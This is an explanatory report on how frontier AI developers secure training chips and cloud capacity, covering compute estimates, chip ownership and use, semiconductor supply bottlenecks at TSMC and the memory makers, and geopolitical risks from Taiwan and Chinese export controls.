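# How frontier AI developers secure access to training chips and cloud capacity

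## What training compute is, who owns it and who uses it

The companies that train the most capable AI models mostly rent the computers they train them on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, own very little of their hardware. They pay cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave to use chips in their data centres. Two of their main rivals, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of firms that own enormous numbers of chips but need many of them for other things. Of the five developers with the most computing capacity, only SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) has run mainly on its own machines, and in 2026 it rented a whole data centre to Anthropic.

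Compute is the industry's word for this computing capacity. Training compute is the part used to build new models, rather than to run finished ones for users.

Some developers rent capacity partly because lenders prefer more creditworthy tenants. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres. According to reporting by The Information, retold in the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI therefore became a customer of Oracle, which took on the tenancy. Anthropic has lately begun to lease chips directly and to plan dedicated data centres, but it too still depends on other firms' capacity.

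### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers quickly. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, the chips run text through the model, measure how far its predictions of the next word are from the word that came next, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Serving users, which the industry calls inference, uses the finished model without changing its parameters. The chips run a user's request through the model and produce the reply piece by piece.

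No single chip could carry out a large training run. A job that fills 16,000 chips for three months would take one chip 4,000 years, and the model would not fit in its memory. Developers therefore split the model and the text among thousands of chips. The chips must keep combining their partial results before any of them can go on, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. For this reason, developers prefer to put the chips in one building, or a few neighbouring ones, with very fast links inside. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and by the end of that year it had built a cluster of 100,000. OpenAI wanted sites with 20 to 40 times the compute of an ordinary 50-megawatt data centre, all joined by fibre in one location, as Cleanview reported in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Since August 2024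 the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress and whose estimates are the source of most public numbers on this subject.

Inference is easier to spread over many sites than training, because each request needs only a small group of chips. The same chips can do both. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that in October 2025 Anthropic was using most of Project Rainier, a cluster of Amazon chips spread over three states, to serve users. It used some of those chips for training in the evenings and paused the training runs when demand rose during the day. "Training compute" therefore refers to how chips are used. A developer that runs short can take chips from its researchers to serve its customers, or the reverse, and a developer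 that loses a data centre has to make that choice under pressure.

### How to count it

Counting chips is the simplest measure of computing power but a poor one, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's seventh-generation TPU, which is worth about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak speed of 1,299 trillion operations a second and is worth about 0.66 H100e, so the million Trainium2 chips used for Claude in October 2025 came to roughly 660,000 H100e. The measure leaves out the task and the chip's memory and connections, which also affect how much useful work the chip does.

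Companies tend to describe their computing capacity by the electric power their data centres can draw, measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes. Some figures cover only the chips, while others cover all the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. A site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so different companies' figures may not be comparable.

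Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts to H100e. OpenAI gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts, or 1,900 megawatts. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,453 watts, so a megawatt runs 688 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, which makes 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales, with about three chips of the older type for every two of the newer. That mix averages 945 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.8 million H100e for all 1,900 megawatts.

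The full model also counts some even older chips, allows for rounding, and includes a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's power figure referred to whole sites. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The median result is 1.74 million H100e, and 90% of the results lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. The closeness of the two results supports the estimate, since the methods rely on mostly different evidence. The results for the end of 2024 are further apart (384,000 from power, 506,000 from spending), so the growth rates are less certain than the latest total.

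### Who owns the chips

Five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

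Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so these shares are estimates. Epoch AI starts with sellers' revenue. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and counts a chip from the moment the seller books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. By that count the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, but perhaps only 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation took half a year.

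### Who uses them

Ownership is a poor guide to which developer can train what. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of developers' chip use in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, covering research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e, median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
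| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's, plus a little rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own |

The quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. OpenAI's estimate starts from its own disclosure. Anthropic's starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an incentive to make a rival look small. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 suggests an even lower figure. It was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year or paid less per chip, which could explain the gap. Amazon's Indiana campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, supports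 the estimate because it held some 470,000 H100e by itself.

DeepMind's figure is the least certain of the large estimates. Epoch AI takes Google's 5 million H100e, assumes that 69% were running, and splits those evenly between Google's cloud business and everything else, because Google's finance chief described the division that way. It then assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other, which gives 1.58 million H100e. Those last two percentages are informed guesses, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and so is its assumption that about half of Meta's chips serve the frontier lab while the rest are used to select posts and advertisements. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind could therefore easily be an artefact of the assumptions about Google's chips, but its lead over Anthropic is probably real.

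The evidence for OpenAI's growth is stronger. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents, capacity grew faster, from about 100,000 to 1.7 million, or seventeenfold in two years, because each generation of chips does more computation per watt.

The five developers were not using most of the world's AI chips. Their medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, out of about 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. The chips that the five developers did not use went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video models, and other uses. A company that rents could still bid for some of this capacity, but it would compete with many other bidders, some of whom own the chips.

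It is harder to tell how much of a developer's compute goes to training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving users. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. Anthropic leaned much further towards research in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article based on the company's prospectus, calculates that at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year before, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. These are shares of spending, which may not match shares of chips. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, so the split reflects how it rationed its compute as much as how it would have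 liked to use it.

The fleets have grown a great deal since December 2025. According to November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the same quarter. That is more than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier.

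Most of the larger figures in circulation describe plans. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, years ahead of schedule. Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) that this was capacity under signed contracts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* found over 9 gigawatts planned across seven sites, of which the most advanced, in Abilene, Texas, was running at about 0.6 gigawatts.

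### The chain behind a rented chip

A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes a training chip to a design by Nvidia, Google, Amazon or another firm. A cloud host then buys the chip, installs it, powers it and rents it to a developer. Google and Amazon both design chips and host them, and they and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with those of the developers who rent from them. Governments can intervene at any stage. They can restrict what a foundry makes or a designer sells abroad, deny a host permits or power, or act against the developer directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its prospectus, as described by Reuters in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted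 the restrictions.

For a developer at the end of this chain, compute security means assurance that it will have the compute it plans on, when it needs it, on terms it can accept. It depends on how much compute the developer can get, when it arrives, what it costs, and who can take it away. Protecting chips from theft and hacking is a separate subject.

Even with willing suppliers, developers find it difficult to order the right amount of compute because they must commit before they know how many customers they will have. Ordering too much reduces their profit margins, while ordering too little leads to usage limits and outages, which Anthropic's paying customers were experiencing in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Timing can matter more than the amount of compute. OpenAI turned down an expansion of its Abilene site partly because it could get Nvidia's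 newest chips sooner in other states, Bass and Ghaffary reported in *Sachin Katti*, a profile of the executive who runs OpenAI's buildout. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and developers that need more compute at short notice generally pay more than those that committed early.

Owners and renters answer the last question differently. Anthropic warned investors that the compute it gets from other companies could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. DeepMind doesn't depend on an outside provider, but Google can always decide that a chip earns more when rented to a cloud customer, such as Anthropic. Doing well on one question may also mean doing worse on another. When Anthropic needed capacity quickly in 2026, it rented Colossus 1, a finished data centre with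 about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Anthropic got a large amount of compute at once, possibly at a steep premium, but SpaceXAI can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial period ends in early 2027.

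## How an AI chip is made and where production is concentrated

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips that frontier developers train on, but none of them owns a factory that can make these chips. They depend on TSMC, which produces about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. Three companies supply the stacked memory that sits beside each processor, and TSMC joins the memory to the processor. Even a developer with a firm cloud contract therefore depends on these few factories to make enough chips.

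### From design to server

Designers spend years on a chip's layout, often with a partner. Broadcom works with Google on its TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with Trainium. The foundry uses the finished layout to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

The foundry prints those patterns on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the silicon and deposit new material along the printed lines. The plant repeats this for dozens of layers, which takes about three months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV lithography machines. TSMC, its rivals Samsung and Intel, and the large memory makers all buy from ASML. American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials,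 Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make most of the other machines.

Foundries name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres, though that length no longer matches any part of the chip. A smaller number means a later generation with smaller, more efficient transistors. Nvidia's H100 and its successor Blackwell use a variant of the 5-nanometre process, and the Rubin chips that follow use a 3-nanometre process. One wafer holds several dozen AI dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing, and many of them fail. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its estimates of chip components, gives the usual share of working dies for these processes as 50% to 85%, with larger dies failing more often.

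High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory dies with vertical connections, which let the processor read from all of them at once. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it, and SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025. Micron had roughly a fifth of the market in one quarter of mid-2025, when its HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion and Epoch AI estimates the total was about $9.5 billion. The two Korean companies make their HBM in South Korea, and Micron, an American company, makes most of its HBM in Japan and Taiwan. TSMC makes the bottom layer of some of the newest stacks on its 3-nanometre lines.

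TSMC then joins the processor and memory using a packaging process called CoWoS, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. When a package fails, TSMC has to discard the dies and memory too. The simpler version of CoWoS succeeds 95% to 99% of the time, and the more complex version that Blackwell needs succeeds somewhat less often.

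Server makers, chiefly the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, mount the finished chips on circuit boards, add ordinary processors, network links and cooling, and build them into racks. Their plants are in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (the only maker) | Netherlands | Before production starts |
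| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | Mostly Taiwan | Finished about 10 weeks before the chip is sold |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | Needed about 8 weeks before |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Starts about 8 weeks before |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | After the chip is finished |

The times in the table are Epoch AI's central estimates, and they vary by several weeks from chip to chip. In a separate summary of the same research, Epoch AI gives 16 weeks for logic. The ten-week figure starts from the finished wafer, because TSMC books its revenue when wafers ship. The wafer spends three months in the plant before that, so a chip takes about five months to go from blank silicon to sale. Server assembly and installation come after the sale.

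### How much of the world's output AI chips use

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A fuller version of Epoch AI's model gives slightly lower figures of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Nvidia alone took 59% of CoWoS, 69% of HBM and 7% of logic.

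None of the companies publishes these shares, so Epoch AI had to estimate both supply and demand. For logic wafers, it started with the revenue TSMC reports for each process. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that makes 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives about 445,000 worldwide. For HBM, Epoch AI divided a supplier's revenue by its market share and checked the total against Micron's estimate that the 2025 market was worth $35 billion. TSMC discloses no figure for CoWoS, so Epoch AI interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025.

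To calculate demand, Epoch AI took its estimates of how many chips each company sold and shifted them back in time by the lags in the table. It added chips that the companies had made but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could not sell because of US export controls. It then multiplied the number of each type of chip by the silicon, memory and packaging each one needs, with an allowance for failures.

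The weakest inputs are the chip counts, which Epoch AI infers from revenue, and the CoWoS capacity. The model also leaves out any parts that Google's and Amazon's suppliers hold in stock, which probably makes its estimates of those two companies' shares too low. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's and AMD's packaging are close to those of the bank JP Morgan, but its estimate of 81,000 CoWoS wafers for Google's TPUs in 2025 is well below the bank's 96,000. Agreement between such estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity from other analysts. The main result still holds, because the gap between 10% and 90% is far larger than any plausible error.

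Manufacturers produce HBM and CoWoS almost entirely for AI chips, so AI chips would take most of both even in a glut, and a 90% share does not in itself prove a shortage. The shares matter because they show whom a chip designer can outbid. Phones, laptops and network equipment use most of the world's advanced logic wafers, so Nvidia can get more wafers by paying more than a phone company will. Packaging and memory have almost no other buyers to outbid, so output grows only when someone builds another production line. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint than packaging or memory in 2024 and 2025.

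### What one gigawatt requires

The same formulas can be used to estimate how much of this supply a large cluster uses. Suppose a developer wants one gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips, counting power for the computing equipment but not cooling. At 2,090 watts for each chip and its share of the server, a gigawatt runs about 478,000 chips. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks and two processor dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print.

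An interposer for two such dies and eight stacks is about 54 millimetres square, and about 16 fit on a round wafer. If 90% of the packages work, the cluster's 478,000 chips need 478,000 ÷ (16 × 0.9), or about 33,000 CoWoS wafers. If each logic wafer holds 60 dies and 70% of them work, the cluster also needs about 25,000 logic wafers, allowing for the dies lost in failed packages.

| Component | Amount for one gigawatt | Share of 2025 world supply |
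|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 33,000 | 5–6% |
| HBM | 100 million gigabytes (about 4 million stacks) | 4% or more |
| Logic wafers (5-nanometre class) | 25,000 | 1% |

The assumed yields and the assumed 16 packages per wafer could easily be off by 10% or more. If only 14 packages fit on a wafer, the cluster needs 38,000 CoWoS wafers. The HBM share is a lower bound because it uses Epoch AI's figure of $12 to $15 per gigabyte for an older, cheaper type of memory. A cluster of B300s, Nvidia's later version of the chip, would need 50% more memory per chip.

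Making ten gigawatts of these chips, roughly the capacity OpenAI has under contract in the United States, would take about 330,000 CoWoS wafers. Nvidia used about 377,000 for all its customers in 2025.

### How the shortage moved

Packaging was the scarce step at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines quickly, and the designers' share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

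The shortage moved to memory during 2025. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a B300 carries 288, so Nvidia's consumption nearly tripled while the market doubled. By the last quarter the four designers were taking 97% of world supply. Part of that rise came from the loss of Chinese buyers, who bought large amounts until new US export controls took effect in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. Their exit would have raised the American designers' share even in an unchanged market. But SK Hynix and Micron had no HBM left to sell for the year, which suggests the scarcity was real. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for most of the increase.

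In 2026 wafers became scarce as well. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use 3-nanometre wafers and reached production at about the same time. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Phone makers were the main source of extra wafers, because rising memory prices had weakened demand for phones. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield 700,000 more Rubin chips. But as AI takes more of these wafers, chip designers have fewer other buyers to outbid, as is already the case with packaging and memory.

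In April, TSMC told investors that it was adding 3-nanometre plants, although it does not normally expand a process that has reached its planned capacity. Its 3-nanometre wafers rose from 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter to 33% in the third (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*).

Packaging had meanwhile tightened again. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed a competing process from Intel (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity. Newer chips make the shortage worse because they tie up test equipment for longer. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take seven times as long,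 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Memory also remains short, and SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, as Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) reported in October.

Parts outside the chip have also run short. In March, Broadcom product director Natarajan Ramachandran said TSMC's capacity limits had "choked the supply chain in 2026" and named lasers and printed circuit boards as further constraints (CNA, *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck*). Lasers send data through the optical fibres that link a cluster's servers. Delivery times for the circuit boards in these optical connections had grown from about six weeks to six months, according to Liberal.gr's *Broadcom*, a Greek account of the same briefing. Ramachandran expected new suppliers to ease both shortages eventually,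 but EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) still listed them as current limits in December.

In late 2026, TSMC's newest wafers, its packaging and HBM are all in short supply, so relieving one shortage would not produce many more chips. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said in October that his company's biggest constraint was capital (KSL, *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*). More money would not shorten the wait for a CoWoS line today, but capital may matter most in the years ahead because new factories need funding.

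### Why new supply takes years

A foundry has to commit to a new process long before it knows who will buy the chips. TSMC told analysts in July that it needs five to seven years to develop a generation such as A14, its successor to 2-nanometre, build the plants and reach high volume. Customers who change foundries have to learn the new process, make test chips and redesign their products around it, which TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said takes about five years.

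Adding capacity for an existing process is faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which it plans to open in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Packaging lines take even less time to add, but their machines have become harder to get. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put the wait for them at no less than seven to nine months. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC now pays list price for its tools instead of bargaining, so that they arrive on time.

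TSMC's caution has also delayed expansion. A plant that opens during a slump loses a great deal of money, and TSMC distrusts its customers' combined forecasts. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to take a large share of the same market. TSMC's staff therefore visit data centres to check that buildings and racks are ready for the chips. SemiAnalysis criticises this caution, pointing out that TSMC's spending on new plants and equipment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

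TSMC has raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It has nearly 25 building projects under way worldwide and is converting 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre wafers. Goldman Sachs analysts expect CoWoS output to average about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, 227,500 in 2027 and 290,000 in 2028, according to Comptoir du Hardware. Other forecasts for 2027 are closer to 200,000, which would be nearly double the 2026 figure. Wei still expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

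Memory makers face the same delays, and large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. Those machines would still have to come from ASML, which also supplies TSMC and other chipmakers.

### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC's expansion plans do little to reduce the dependence on Taiwan. It is building 13 plants for advanced wafers and packaging there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei explained that TSMC reserves its land in Taiwan for its newest process because production engineers need to work closely with the researchers who developed it. Production of the most advanced chips will therefore continue to start in Taiwan.

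Earthquakes are the most frequent danger, and TSMC has coped with them well. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Taiwan's east coast in April 2024, and TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. A smaller one in January 2025, nearer its Tainan plants, ruined some wafers and cost the company about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million). Both losses were small compared with quarterly revenue, which is now above $40 billion. An earthquake directly under Hsinchu or Tainan could do much more damage, but it would be local and repairs could start at once.

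Power is a more persistent weakness. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, generates close to half its electricity from liquefied natural gas, and can store only about two weeks' supply of the gas. In mid-April 2026, during the Middle East crisis, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas "through at least May". It also held safety stocks of helium and hydrogen, which it buys from suppliers in several regions, and expected no near-term disruption. Production continued, but TSMC's assurance extended only about six weeks ahead, even though ships could reach Taiwan's ports freely.

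China claims Taiwan as its territory, and its armed forces practised sealing off the island's main ports in October 2024. A blockade could stop finished chips from leaving and gas, chemicals and spare parts from arriving for as long as Beijing maintained it. It would also stop much of the server industry and some of Micron's memory production. Samsung and Intel could not make up the difference, because they have a small share of advanced production and a chip designed for TSMC's process must be redesigned before anyone else can make it.

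Developers would still have the chips they already use, and hosts would have some months' worth of delivered chips left to install. After that, the world's stock of AI chips would nearly stop growing. This would be a severe shock to companies that have planned on several times as much compute each year, whether they own or rent their chips. Owners would at least keep control of their chips, while renters would have to renew their contracts in a market with almost no new supply.

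### What Arizona can replace

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest attempt to reduce this risk. Its first plant has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Blackwell uses this process, and Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in October 2025. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reported that a second plant should start producing 3-nanometre wafers in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC began making 3-nanometre wafers in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind. A Japanese plant is due to start using the same process in 2028.

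Packaging is the larger gap. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Phoenix but has opened neither. Until it does, or an American partner opens its own line, dies made in Arizona have to be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged into AI chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter digest of Taiwanese reporting, advises chip designers to watch how much of Arizona's output can stay in the United States. The foundry GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, but HBM would still come from Asia. If Taiwan were cut off today, Phoenix could still make processor dies, but nobody could finish them in quantity.

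The investment totals are a poor guide to when this will change. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, for ten wafer plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. At a ceremony there on 4 December 2026, President Trump gave the total as $365 billion, but a TSMC spokesperson said the figure had not risen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. Wei would not give a schedule for the latest $100 billion, saying it depended on the market and customer demand. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas. Producing abroad costs more, and TSMC expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. It can afford that while demand is this strong, but a weaker market would give it a reason to slow down.

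### Chinese controls on materials

China can also interrupt chip production without acting against Taiwan, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium. Chipmaking uses small amounts of these materials, but they are hard to replace. Rare-earth magnets move parts of lithography machines with great precision, and coatings of yttrium compounds protect the chambers where plasma etches wafers.

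Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence to sell seven rare earths abroad, including yttrium. In October 2025 Beijing announced a much broader rule that would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would have decided case by case on goods for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. The rule would have affected ASML's machines and TSMC's plants. Before it took effect, China suspended it until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The licence requirement for the seven rare earths stayed in force.

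Another Chinese control affects the optical parts that Broadcom finds hard to get. Since February 2025 exporters have needed a licence for indium phosphide, the crystal on which manufacturers build many of the lasers for data-centre links. Licensing delays can lengthen the wait for these already scarce lasers.

Stockpiles and second suppliers, like those TSMC has for helium, can cover a delay of weeks or months. They would help much less against a lasting ban, because new mines and refineries outside China take years to build, and the magnets also need factories. A ban would take longer to hurt than a blockade, since existing machines would keep running until they needed parts. It would slow the expansion first, because ASML and the other toolmakers need the materials for every new machine.

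## How scarce chip capacity is divided among buyers

When wafers, packaging and memory all run short, TSMC divides its capacity among the companies that design chips, and the three memory makers do the same with HBM. Nvidia and the other designers then divide their finished chips among cloud companies and AI developers. A developer can therefore lose supply at a stage where it has no contract or influence.

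### Why price does not settle it

In most markets a shortage raises the price until enough buyers drop out. TSMC has raised its prices, but by far too little to have that effect. The processor silicon in a two-die AI chip costs about $950 if a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 42 working dies. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives $150 billion to $200 billion as the likely revenue from about 1.5 million GPUs at a planned campus in Ohio, which is at least $100,000 for each GPU and the equipment around it. Those GPUs will be later generations and may need several times as much silicon, but wafers would still account for only a few per cent of the price.

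Nvidia could pay several times today's wafer price and still make a profit. TSMC is reportedly considering increases of 5% to 10% on advanced wafers for 2027. Customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25%, according to Tom's Hardware. An extra 25% would add about $240 to the cost of a chip, too little to make an AI chip designer cancel an order.

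TSMC probably charges less than it could because it expects to need its customers after the AI boom. Apple will still want wafers if AI spending collapses, and a chip designer that felt exploited could take its next product to Samsung or Intel. But at these prices TSMC has more orders than it can fill, so it has to ration its capacity.

### TSMC's queue

TSMC plans production and assigns capacity based on what each customer expects to need over the coming year. A customer whose needs outgrow its forecast has to ask for more. In early 2026 TSMC turned down such requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Maruccia's summary of reporting by The Information (*TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). Broadcom wanted the capacity for Google's TPUs.

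TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand. The shortage is probably smaller than that fraction suggests, because customers who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to order more than they need. Nvidia's experience is better evidence of a shortage. It had plenty of cash and took 59% of the world's CoWoS packaging in 2025, yet it could not buy more chips at short notice.

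Large, steady buyers get chip capacity first. Apple and Nvidia get much of the 3-nanometre capacity, AMD and Intel get smaller amounts, and Broadcom has struggled to raise its volumes, according to Maruccia in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*. In September 2026 Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Annapurna Labs, the Amazon division that designs Trainium, had gained 3-nanometre capacity after sending TSMC more finished designs. Companies with finished designs have a stronger claim to capacity than those that only have plans. TSMC does not publish its allocations, and both accounts rely on the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes and its supply-chain sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

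The relative positions of TSMC's customers can change. Broadcom rose from TSMC's top ten customers to its top three in about three years because cloud companies hired it to help design their own chips, according to UDN's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*, a Taiwanese news report. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's packaging capacity to grow in 2027 and Nvidia's to shrink.

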